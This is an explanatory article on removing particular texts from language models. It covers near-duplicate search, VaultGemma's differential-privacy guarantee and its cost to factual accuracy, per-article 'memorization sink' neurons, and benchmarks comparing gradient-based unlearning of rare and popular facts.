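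Altering a finished model also requires finding the copies, because the forget set lists particular texts too. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods failed to remove the effect of training texts that resembled the target. The Stanford researchers tested three methods on 90 memorized passages and found that slightly changed prompts drew out 10 to 15 more tokens of the original. After unlearning, one model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its opening lines, but it did when the prompt included those lines and more of the poem.

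Varied wording might nevertheless make content easier to unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), each fact was easier to remove from models that had learned it from several paraphrases than from models that had learned it from a single description. The experiments added the facts by further training an existing model, so the developer knew where all the paraphrases were, which is rarely the case with text collected from the web.

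### The cost of casting the net too wide

When Liu and colleagues removed only exact matches to the passages on their list, they took out 0.05% of the training tokens. Their stricter deletion removed every stretch that shared ten consecutive tokens with a listed passage, which took out 1.6%. Lowering the threshold to five tokens took out 31%. Five-token sequences are often ordinary phrases, so most of that text probably had nothing to do with the passages. The list was also very long, and a single removal request would take out much less text.

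The more serious harm from a single deletion request may be that it also removes particular pages nobody asked to remove. A low MinHash threshold applied to one French commune's article could delete the articles on its neighbors, and a small town's article might contain most of what the model could learn about the town. Deleting everything that an embedding search matches to a newspaper's investigation could remove other newspapers' independent reporting on the same company.

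When a developer deduplicates a whole collection, some mistakes of this kind are acceptable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that runs exact hashing, then MinHash, then a comparison based on the number of edits between two texts, and its developers accept some false positives to make the pipeline faster. One wrongly removed page or missed copy hardly matters among billions of pages, but in a deletion request, one missed copy could be enough to preserve an address. It therefore makes sense to search broadly for candidates and then check each one against the purpose of the request. This is feasible for a single news item but much harder for text with 20,000 near-duplicates.

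## VaultGemma, a model in which no single passage matters much

A developer could limit in advance how much a model learns from any one passage, instead of searching for every copy of a page after a removal request. Google did this with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it released in September 2025. The limit comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about the training method.

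### What the guarantee promises

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, use the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premiums whether or not that smoker took part in the study. Differential privacy aims to hide what depends on one participant's record while preserving the general finding.

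The introductory chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) gives an example in which one record matters. A company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns $630,000. Adding random noise of several thousand dollars to each average would hide the salary and still give a fair idea of what the company pays.

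For language models, let A be a training method, D a collection of text, and D′ the same collection without one unit of text. The method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set R of possible models

Pr[A(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in R] + δ

and if the inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged. The definition of unlearning has the same form, but it covers only the texts that someone has asked to remove. Here the inequality must hold for every unit in the collection before anyone asks.

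*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, reports a privacy guarantee for sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. If a model trained without a private person's address would produce it once in a million attempts, adding one sequence with the address could raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million.

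If somebody asks Google to remove a page that fills one sequence, Google could therefore leave the model unchanged and still satisfy the definition of unlearning with these values of ε and δ. It is debatable whether a factor of 7.4 is close enough, and the factor grows quickly with the number of sequences to remove.

### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of sequences and uses the average to update the weights. VaultGemma's training program computed a gradient for each sequence separately and shrank any that exceeded a fixed length. This step, called clipping, keeps an unusual sequence from having an outsized effect. The program then summed the clipped gradients, added random noise drawn from a bell curve, and used the result to update the weights.

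The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit, so in any one direction it was typically smaller than the largest push a single sequence could give the weights. That wouldn't hide a sequence very well from an observer who knew which batch contained it, but the program also picked the batches at random. The collection has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch had about 518,000 of them. A given sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a particular batch, and on average it came up about four times in 100,000 updates.

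A rough calculation suggests why repeated text can still affect the model despite the noise. If updates simply add up and every copy of a text produces the largest possible update in the same direction, one sequence contributes about 4 units over all of training. The noise partly cancels out and comes to about 0.614 × √100,000, or 194 units, so a text would need about 48 copies to match the noise. A single fact would probably need more, because it takes up only a few of a sequence's 1,024 tokens and accounts for only part of the sequence's update.

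### Ten copies of one text

Before training, the VaultGemma team split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Repeated sequences count as separate units, so the stated guarantee doesn't directly cover a text with several copies.

It does imply a weaker guarantee for groups. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives the standard rule. For k units, ε becomes kε, and δ becomes

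δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The table applies this to the address that a model would otherwise produce once in a million attempts.

| Copies | ε | δ | Highest chance that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 100% |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | 100% |

With ten copies, e^ε is about 485 million, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a model that produces the address every time. With 13, δ exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any training method, private or not. A page the team sampled seven times would also have lost its protection in this example, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

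Looser versions of the rule give a larger δ for ten copies. One gives 0.07, and another, k × e^(kε) × δ, gives 0.53. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) explains how to tighten the second. The choice of version hardly matters when ε is 20.

All these figures are upper limits, and the real effect of ten copies may be much smaller. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that ε and δ can't describe the effect on groups exactly. In the rough arithmetic above, ten copies contribute about 40 units against 194 units of noise. The model may well fail to learn a text that appears ten times, but the published guarantee doesn't ensure this.

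The same private information about a person may appear in texts that don't look like copies of each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that protecting a unit of data protects somebody's privacy only when that unit contains all the private information about them. An address could appear in a directory, a court record and a club newsletter, which would be three separate units. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where data can be clearly linked to users. Ordinary web pages often have no clear link to particular users.

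Sinha and McKenna write that, under this guarantee, if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. This matches the difference between the address and Dante's birthplace, but it doesn't establish whether the model could provide a fact supported by 10 or 100 sequences.

### Tests for memorized text

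The VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed up to 10% of the continuation to differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

A uniform sample probably contains mostly text with few copies, which models rarely reproduce anyway. Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights and shares VaultGemma's data mixture, and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model similar in size to VaultGemma. One of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash,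 a string of random-looking characters that a model could hardly have produced by chance.

This result is compatible with the guarantee, which gives little or no protection to repeated text. It also suggests that private training reduced recitation by less than the first test implied. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because Gemma 2 2B is larger and Llama was trained on different data. Diwan and colleagues also couldn't search VaultGemma's training data, so a passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear thousands of times in that data or not at all.

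They also tried 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. Without access to the training data, they couldn't tell whether the model had memorized these details.

### The loss of factual knowledge

On TriviaQA, VaultGemma answered 11.24% of questions correctly, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 6.00%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

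The other tests in the comparison are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. The last column of the table gives VaultGemma's advantage over guessing as a share of Gemma 3's.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.16% | 49.28% | 80% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 25% | 51.78% | 71.34% | 58% |
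| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 25% | 39.09% | 61.04% | 39% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 11.24% | 39.75% | 28% |

The score dropped most on the test that depends most on recalling individual facts, as expected if private training suppresses rare facts. But the HellaSwag score also dropped sharply, so the noise evidently damaged more than the model's recall of facts.

Gemma 3 also had a different data mixture and a later training recipe, so some of the 28.5-point gap on TriviaQA may have nothing to do with privacy. But the gap would probably be wider if both models had been trained with the same amount of computation, because VaultGemma's batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes over its collection. Ramesh and colleagues cite an estimate that, with 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights and the best non-private one about 10 billion.

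### More false claims

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often the models get facts wrong when writing freely. They prompted each model with the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A second model split the text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Topics | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
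|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 articles on AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| 231 articles on science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| 250 random articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is the most useful comparison because it shares VaultGemma's data mixture, although it has about twice as many weights. Some of the AI articles, such as the one on GPT-4.5, cover events after Gemma 2's release in 2024, so neither model can have learned about them in training. VaultGemma scored lower even though both models have this disadvantage.

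VaultGemma did no better on science topics than GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 XL could not have trained on the science articles, because they date from after 2020 and its developers left Wikipedia out of its training data. It may have learned about some of these subjects from other pages. VaultGemma probably did train on the articles, but got no visible benefit from them.

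Ramesh and colleagues also further trained GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, with and without differential privacy on the same set of about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including the ones on AI and science. On the AI topics, its score rose from 32.9 to 37.7 without differential privacy. With ε at 16 it was 33.8, and with ε at 8 it was 31.6, slightly below where it started. Scores on topics that GPT-J had already learned about hardly changed, so the noise mostly interfered with learning new facts. The private runs also used much larger batches and differed in other settings, which may account for part of the difference.

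The private models made claims about things they hadn't learned instead of leaving them out. With ε at 8, an article on an AI topic contained 10.2 claims on average, compared with 11.1 without privacy. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for designing algorithms, the ordinary model correctly called it a model but gave it the wrong purpose. Both private models described it as a video game, with details such as two types of enemies.

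Human readers often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether the source supported a claim, but they found the same pattern in a sample of 30 AI topics. For the topics with higher automatic scores, they judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the private model with ε at 16.

### Flatter predictions

To look for a cause, Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the model's probability at each position. The count was higher for the private models, which spread their probability over more alternatives, and the effect was stronger at lower values of ε.

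Flatter predictions don't have to produce errors, because a model that usually picks likely tokens will still get the correct token right if it remains the most likely one. This appears to have happened on text that GPT-J had learned in its original training, where the private and ordinary models largely ranked the same tokens as most likely. On the new articles, their top-ranked tokens matched less often, and the private models made more false claims.

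The theory of facts seen only once gives another reason to expect this. Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by making simple models assign too much probability to records they had trained on. Ramesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with made-up statements linking a person, a food and a place, and compared that method with adding random noise to the model's counts. The noise moved probability toward combinations absent from the training data, and false statements became more common as the noise increased.

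But the private GPT-J models often repeated the same false claim when they wrote about a topic several times, so their errors weren't all random. On the AI topics, the ordinary model made 0.49 recurring true claims for each recurring false one, while the private model with ε at 8 made 0.34. Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice would therefore miss some of its mistakes.

### How often a fact must recur

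In a final experiment, Ramesh and colleagues invented 30 facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained small GPT-2 models on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

Without noise, a GPT-2 model that had already trained on ordinary text learned facts that occurred once per pass. With ε at 30, it needed 60 occurrences per pass, or 900 in total. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts. For an ε of 1,311, which is far too large to guarantee much privacy, one sentence of the paper gives the threshold as 30 occurrences and another gives it as 7. A model that started from random weights needed 30 occurrences at that ε and learned none of the facts at any stricter setting.

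These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which has an ε of 2 and can still answer some trivia questions. The experiment used batches of about 64 sentences, so the noise was much larger relative to the useful signal than in VaultGemma's batches of half a million sequences. Each pass covered only about 580 sentences, so a fact that occurred 60 times made up about a tenth of the training data, and the model still failed to learn it at the stricter settings. The experiment does show that the number of repetitions needed to learn a fact rises steeply as ε falls, and that a model can fail to learn a fact even when it isn't rare.

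VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score suggests that something similar happens in a large private model, since many of those questions have hundreds or thousands of relevant documents in ordinary web collections. But we can't tell from the score how common a fact has to be before private training stops suppressing it. Sorting VaultGemma's answers by the number of relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did for BLOOM, would give a much better idea.

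## Removing one Wikipedia article from a model

VaultGemma's training limits what the model can learn from every passage, including the billions that nobody will ever ask to remove. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan instead let the model learn each document in full but store what is particular to it in a known place, which the developer can switch off later. They trained a one-billion-weight version on Wikipedia's roughly six million articles, going over the collection seven times. Then they switched off individual articles and compared the result with retraining without them. This is the most direct test so far of what a model loses when one document is removed.

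### Shared neurons and sinks

A language model processes text in layers of neurons, small units that each compute one number from their input. In an ordinary model, every neuron is available for every text. Each layer of the Wikipedia model has 500 neurons shared by all articles and another 8,000 that Ghosal and colleagues call sinks. Every article has its own fixed set of 100 sinks. While the model trains on an article, only the shared neurons and that article's sinks are active, so the other 7,900 sinks neither affect the predictions nor change.

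If six million articles each use 100 of 8,000 sinks, about 75,000 articles share each sink. But two articles picked at random have only about one sink in common on average (100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25).

The separation comes from the way models forget, without anyone labeling which sentences are particular to an article. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studied this forgetting. Suppose that an article about a village names its first schoolteacher. On the first pass, the shared neurons and the article's sinks both adjust to predict the name. Before the article comes up again, the model trains on about six million others, none of which mentions the schoolteacher. All of them change the shared neurons, which tends to overwrite the name there. Only about 1 in 80 of them changes any given sink, so more of the name survives in the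 article's sinks.

On the second pass, the model already predicts the name fairly well with the article's sinks active, so the penalty is small and training does little to teach the name to the shared neurons. Over seven passes, the model stores the name mainly in the sinks. Grammar and widely repeated facts produce similar updates across thousands of articles, so they accumulate in the shared neurons.

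Separate evidence suggests that models overwrite what they learn from a single exposure. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each. For 24 of them, they replaced one row of one early batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. The other eight were the comparison group. The 24 models learned the passage from that one exposure and then gradually lost it. Without repeated passes, the Wikipedia model might have had much less article-specific content to remove.

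In the 2025 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues first tried a simpler design that failed, in which repeated texts changed only one group of neurons and all other texts changed only the rest. The model learned less because most of its neurons never trained on the repeated texts. It also got worse when they removed the first group, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on it. Sinks avoid both problems because every text trains the shared neurons, and each sink is active too rarely for the shared neurons to depend on it.

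### Switching off an article

After training, prompts don't come with article labels, so the system computes an embedding of the prompt, finds the article with the most similar embedding and activates that article's sinks. To remove an article, the developer stops using its sinks, and the system activates those of the next-closest article instead. This takes no further training and no access to the other articles.

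Ghosal and colleagues tested the model's knowledge with sentences that have a fact missing. They scored each one with the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers:

truth ratio = P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answers)

Suppose the model gives the schoolteacher's real name a probability of 0.06 and three invented names 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The invented names average 0.02, so the truth ratio is 3. If the real name falls to 0.02 after the removal and the others stay the same, the ratio is 1, and the real name gets no more probability than the average invented name. The measure comes from *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning test about fictional authors. *TOFU* divides the wrong answers' average by the correct answer's probability, so a lower value means more knowledge. It also uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, because a model may give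 an inflated probability to the exact wording it trained on.

The facts in an article fall into three kinds:

| Kind of fact | Support in other articles | Retrained model | Article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | None that lets a model work it out | Loses it | Loses it |
| Inferred | No direct statement, but enough to work it out | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Shared | Stated elsewhere | Keeps it | Keeps it |

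The schoolteacher's name would be unique to the article. The language of the village school might be inferred, since a model with information about the country can predict it. The fact that the river runs through the village would be shared if the river's own article lists the places along it.

With the article's sinks off, the truth ratios closely matched those of the retrained model for all three kinds of fact. The earlier with-and-without experiments would suggest this, but here the researchers could see it for individual facts. The inferred facts resemble the case of Alemayehu Shumye, whose first name gave a model a clue to where he died.

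The shared facts may have survived because they are stored in the shared neurons, or because the next-closest article's sinks supply them. If the removed article is about the village, the next-closest might well be the one about the river. The model should keep the shared facts in either case, but their survival doesn't show where they are stored.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that switching sinks on and off could also measure each document's contribution using little compute, but they haven't yet tested how reliable this would be. Zhang and colleagues needed 400 models to make such measurements.

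### How much the truth ratio can show

The truth ratio is good at detecting whether a model was trained on particular data. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests 20 unlearning measures on 30 models trained with a forget set and 30 trained without it. The truth ratio scored 0.947 for telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance. It hardly changed when the researchers compressed the models' weights to four bits each, but it changed a lot after one more pass of training on the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) likewise rates it highly for detecting knowledge and lower for stability.

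*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) argues that scores of this kind depend heavily on the tester's choice of wording for the answer. This is less of a problem in the Wikipedia experiment, where the switched-off model and the retrained one are asked the same questions. But the dependence on wording is still a good reason not to read much into the size of a ratio.

Averages can also mislead, because a mean truth ratio of 5.8 could come from ten facts that each score 5.8, or from nine that score 1 and one that scores 49. In a smaller version trained on a quarter of Wikipedia, the mean truth ratio with an article's sinks turned on was about 1 when each article had 50 sinks and about 5.8 when each had 250. With 50 sinks, the model had apparently learned so little about individual articles that there was hardly anything to remove.

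The number of sinks per article had no consistent effect on what remained after a removal. More overlap between the articles' sinks left slightly more article-specific knowledge in the shared neurons. With more overlap, other articles overwrite an article's sinks more often, so the sinks preserve their contents less well.

The design didn't seem to make the model less capable. It recalled about as many article-specific facts as an ordinary model of the same size, and it averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model. But both models are weak. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 53% and 51%, so that test could hardly have detected a loss.

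### Why training on the article's text removes too much

Ghosal and colleagues also tried two unlearning methods that train a model further on the text of the article to be removed. Both damaged the model's knowledge of shared facts about as fast as its knowledge of article-specific ones.

The basic method of this type is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to increase the model's loss on the forget set, so every sentence in the article becomes less likely, including those stating facts that also appear in other articles.

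Two collections might both contain the village article, but the second also has fifty other articles that mention the river, while the first has none. After seven passes, a model trained on either collection might give the river's name a probability of 0.95 where it appears in the article. If the developer retrains without the article, the first model should lose the fact and the second should keep it. But gradient ascent lowers the name's probability by a similar amount in both models, because it uses the same sentence and nearly the same prediction, and not the other articles that distinguish the two cases.

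In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a controlled version of this problem. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as interviews and career timelines. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes 12 who appear in no other. They trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on all five documents and then tried to remove one. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant of gradient ascent that trains the model to assign the text a lower probability than the original model did.

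| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five | Facts only in one of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO plus training on the other four | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |

Retraining removed most of what only the deleted document had taught and had little effect on the rest. Gradient ascent left about a quarter of the unique content recoverable by this measure, yet nearly halved the score on facts that appeared in four remaining documents. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once the score in the last column fell below 70, so some damage there was inevitable. Because this rule stopped the methods at different stages of forgetting, the last three rows are a poor basis for ranking them. The rule doesn't explain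 why scores also fell on the facts with the most support.

Training on the other four documents at the same time should in principle supply the missing information, since they state all the shared facts, but it didn't prevent the damage in these runs. Specifying more explicitly what the model should keep seems to work better. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a Llama model with three billion weights, using GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted material with ordinary training on material to keep.

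With training data adapted from an earlier benchmark, GradDiff reduced the model's accuracy on other facts about the same space shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, from 44% to zero. The model also stopped correctly identifying the first letter to repeat in the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues then wrote new training questions that marked in detail the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep, covering facts about the shuttle, other accidents and unrelated uses of the name. Average accuracy on everything the model should keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%, and the share of target facts it still revealed fell from 16% to 4%. Most of the other methods they tested also improved with the new questions.

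Writing such questions for each article would require working out what every other article teaches. The sinks make this unnecessary because, before anyone requests a removal, training on all the other articles has largely separated what only that article teaches from what the others also teach.

### Closely matching is not the same as retraining

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, point out that this design gives results close to those of retraining, but not identical. Their own work is on image generators. They prove that removal is exact if, among other conditions, each source's component depends only on that source's data. The Wikipedia model doesn't meet this condition, because every article also trains the shared neurons and may leave traces there.

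To meet it, Murata and colleagues keep an existing model fixed and train a separate add-on for each source, such as one artist's work. A rule chosen in advance decides how much each add-on contributes to an image. Leaving one out then gives exactly the model they would have built without that source. The guarantee doesn't cover the fixed model, which keeps anything it had already learned from the artist's images. The add-ons also can't learn from one another's data, which is a serious drawback for an encyclopedia whose articles overlap heavily.

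Tests of behavior are more informative than a comparison of weights for judging how close the Wikipedia model came to a retrained one, because a small change in the data can move the weights a long way without a matching change in behavior. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, changing one row of one batch moved the final weights up to 44% as far as a different random seed would have, even though the models had largely lost the passage.

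The removed article's content also stays in the model's weights file. Anyone who has the file and knows which sinks belong to the article could switch them back on. A developer could delete those 100 sinks, but other articles use them too. Each deletion would remove about 1.25% of every other article's remaining sinks, so after 100 deletions the average article would have about 28 left. The design therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

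### Copies and the choice of sources

The developer has to decide before training what counts as one source. Ghosal and colleagues note that a copyright request might call for grouping text by publisher or author, while a privacy request might concern a single document. If each article is one source and someone objects to a single sentence in a long article, the developer can remove either all of the article's unique content or none of it. Ghosal and colleagues leave requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

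Copies make it harder to choose what counts as a source. In the 2025 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues repeated some short stories many times and deliberately gave some repetitions the wrong label, which assigned them the wrong sinks. The method still worked with 10% of the labels wrong, but isolated the stories much less well with 50% wrong. On the open web, fifty sites might carry the same news item, and treating each site as a source would give every copy different sinks. The model would then learn the item's wording much as it learns a shared fact. Grouping the copies under one label would help, but only if the developer found them before training.

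The earlier system also isolated text less completely. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed just over half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The researchers tested each model with all its sinks switched off, so it lost its memory of every repeated text at once. In the Wikipedia model, one article's sinks can be switched off while another's stay on. Its sinks also overlap far less, because each article uses about 1% of the pool, compared with 30% for each text in the main small-scale experiments of 2025. This may partly explain the closer match.

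Sorting facts into unique, inferred and shared depends on finding the other articles that support them. Ghosal and colleagues describe shared facts as those that semantically related articles also contain. A passing remark in an unrelated article could also support a fact, and a search limited to related articles might miss it.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that a model's knowledge of a fact can depend on training examples that aren't labeled as stating it. They further trained a small model on about 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia-style sentences, labeled by the facts they state. They then chose 50 facts the model had learned from this data and retrained it without the 11,522 examples labeled as stating them. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 points, from about 86%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by the best gradient-based method lowered it by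 46 points, although that selection included only 28% of the labeled examples. Some of the examples in the selection taught a general pattern of answers, and removing the selection also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by about 14 points.

If a fact survives the removal of an article, the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the model inferred it or learned it from a statement that nobody found. Comparing the model with a retrained one avoids part of this problem, because we can test whether the fact survives without having to explain why.

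"Unique" in this experiment also means unique within Wikipedia, the model's only training data. The village schoolteacher might also appear on a local history site and in a digitized newspaper, so a model trained on the whole web could retain the name after the article is removed. Removing one Wikipedia article from a commercial model would probably take away even less than it did here.

Ghosal and colleagues haven't tried the design on models much larger than a billion weights. They also route each prompt to one article, so a question that needs unique facts from two articles can draw on only one set of sinks. They tested only base models, and the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot could move article-specific content into the shared neurons. They suggest adding a term to that training to encourage the model to keep the sources separate, but they have not tested it.

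## Unlearning rare facts and well-known facts

Most developers have an ordinary model with no sinks to switch off, so they have to change its weights. Gradient methods can do this, though they damaged shared knowledge when applied to a single article. A fact with thousands of supporting documents might be harder to remove this way than one with a handful, because training reinforced it more often. Two 2026 benchmarks test this on real facts. Both papers conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but their numbers are more mixed.

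### Two measures of popularity

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) introduced DUET (called DUAL in some versions), a set of 28,600 question-answer pairs. They started from 57,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Poland, capital, Warsaw), and kept only those that Llama 3.1 8B could already supply. They measured a fact's popularity by adding the number of Wikipedia sitelinks for its subject to the number for its object. Sitelinks connect a Wikidata entry to the Wikipedia pages about it in different languages.

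The same group built UNLamb for *The Silence of the Facts* (2026). UNLamb has 11,600 pairs from PopQA, whose facts also come from Wikidata. It measures a fact's popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

Neither measure counts training documents. Adding the two sitelink totals also makes some obscure facts look popular. DUET gives the fact that Cayenne is in France a score of 2,445, slightly more than the 2,435 for Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Most of Cayenne's score presumably comes from France's total, so it is a poor guide to how many documents mention the two together. Both scores seem too high to be the sum of two entries' sitelinks, so DUET may be counting some other kind of link.

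DUET also focuses heavily on places. About half of its questions concern cities, countries or landmarks, and about a third concern cities alone. The main experiments use only the city questions.

### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Borisiuk and colleagues compared the released Llama model, which learned its facts in pretraining (the original training on a large collection of text), with a copy they fine-tuned (trained further) on all of DUET. They tried to remove either the 482 least popular or the 482 most popular city facts, then tested the models on 500 other city facts. The table shows the results for NPO. Another language model scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1.

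| Model | Facts to remove | Accuracy on those facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Rare | 0.584 → 0.349 | 0.839 → 0.745 |
| Pretrained | Popular | 0.915 → 0.793 | 0.839 → 0.823 |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 0.773 → 0.521 | 0.862 → 0.828 |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 0.862 → 0.276 | 0.862 → 0.683 |

At this setting, popular facts were harder to remove than rare ones from the pretrained model but easier to remove from the fine-tuned model, where they lost more than twice as much accuracy. Unlearning popular facts in the fine-tuned model also reduced accuracy on the other facts more than unlearning rare facts did.

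The paper emphasizes that the pretrained model's score on popular facts rose after unlearning, from 0.766 to 0.922 on ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one. The researchers suggest that unlearning acted as extra training on familiar facts. But judged accuracy fell at the same time, so a change in how the model phrased its answers seems at least as likely an explanation.

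Two results for Gemma 7B were the reverse of the pattern for Llama. In the pretrained version, gradient ascent cut the word-overlap score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032, a much larger drop than on rare facts. In the fine-tuned version, NPO left the score on popular facts at 0.961 but reduced the score on rare facts to 0.298.

The effect of unlearning also depended on how the researchers had fine-tuned the model. They mostly used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After LoRA fine-tuning, NPO reduced Llama's word-overlap score on popular facts to 0.364. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the same unlearning settings left the score at 0.997.

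*PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, found a larger gap between removing fine-tuned knowledge and removing pretrained knowledge. Removing fine-tuned knowledge lowered the score on a general test by at most about 10% of its original value, while removing pretrained knowledge lowered it by over 90%. In *DUET*, scores on two general tests changed by no more than 3% in either case, so the damage evidently depends on the model and method. Still, success at removing invented facts that a model has just been taught, as in *TOFU*, is weak evidence that a method can remove facts the model learned from the web.

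### Damage to related facts

For UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights on all the facts before removing any. Only the largest model learned nearly all the facts. After trying to remove the rarest or most popular 10%, they also tested the models on related facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, these include other facts about France and other questions whose answer is Paris.

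The table gives word-overlap scores for the largest model. All of them were at least 0.969 before unlearning. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for the target facts toward a random direction.

| Method | Facts to remove | Target facts | Same subject | Same answer | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Rare | 0.633 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.867 |
| Gradient ascent | Popular | 0.191 | 0.318 | 0.564 | 0.409 |
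| GradDiff | Rare | 0.852 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| GradDiff | Popular | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| NPO | Rare | 0.763 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| NPO | Popular | 0.411 | 0.773 | 0.834 | 0.831 |
| RMU | Rare | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.597 | 0.622 |
| RMU | Popular | 0.882 | 0.389 | 0.696 | 0.596 |

GradDiff and RMU removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones. Gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts, but did more damage elsewhere. Some of that damage comes simply from removing more. For each point lost on other facts, NPO achieved similar reductions on rare and popular targets, 3.9 and 3.7 points. With gradient ascent, the reductions were 2.8 and 1.4 points, so removing popular facts did twice as much damage to other facts per point removed.

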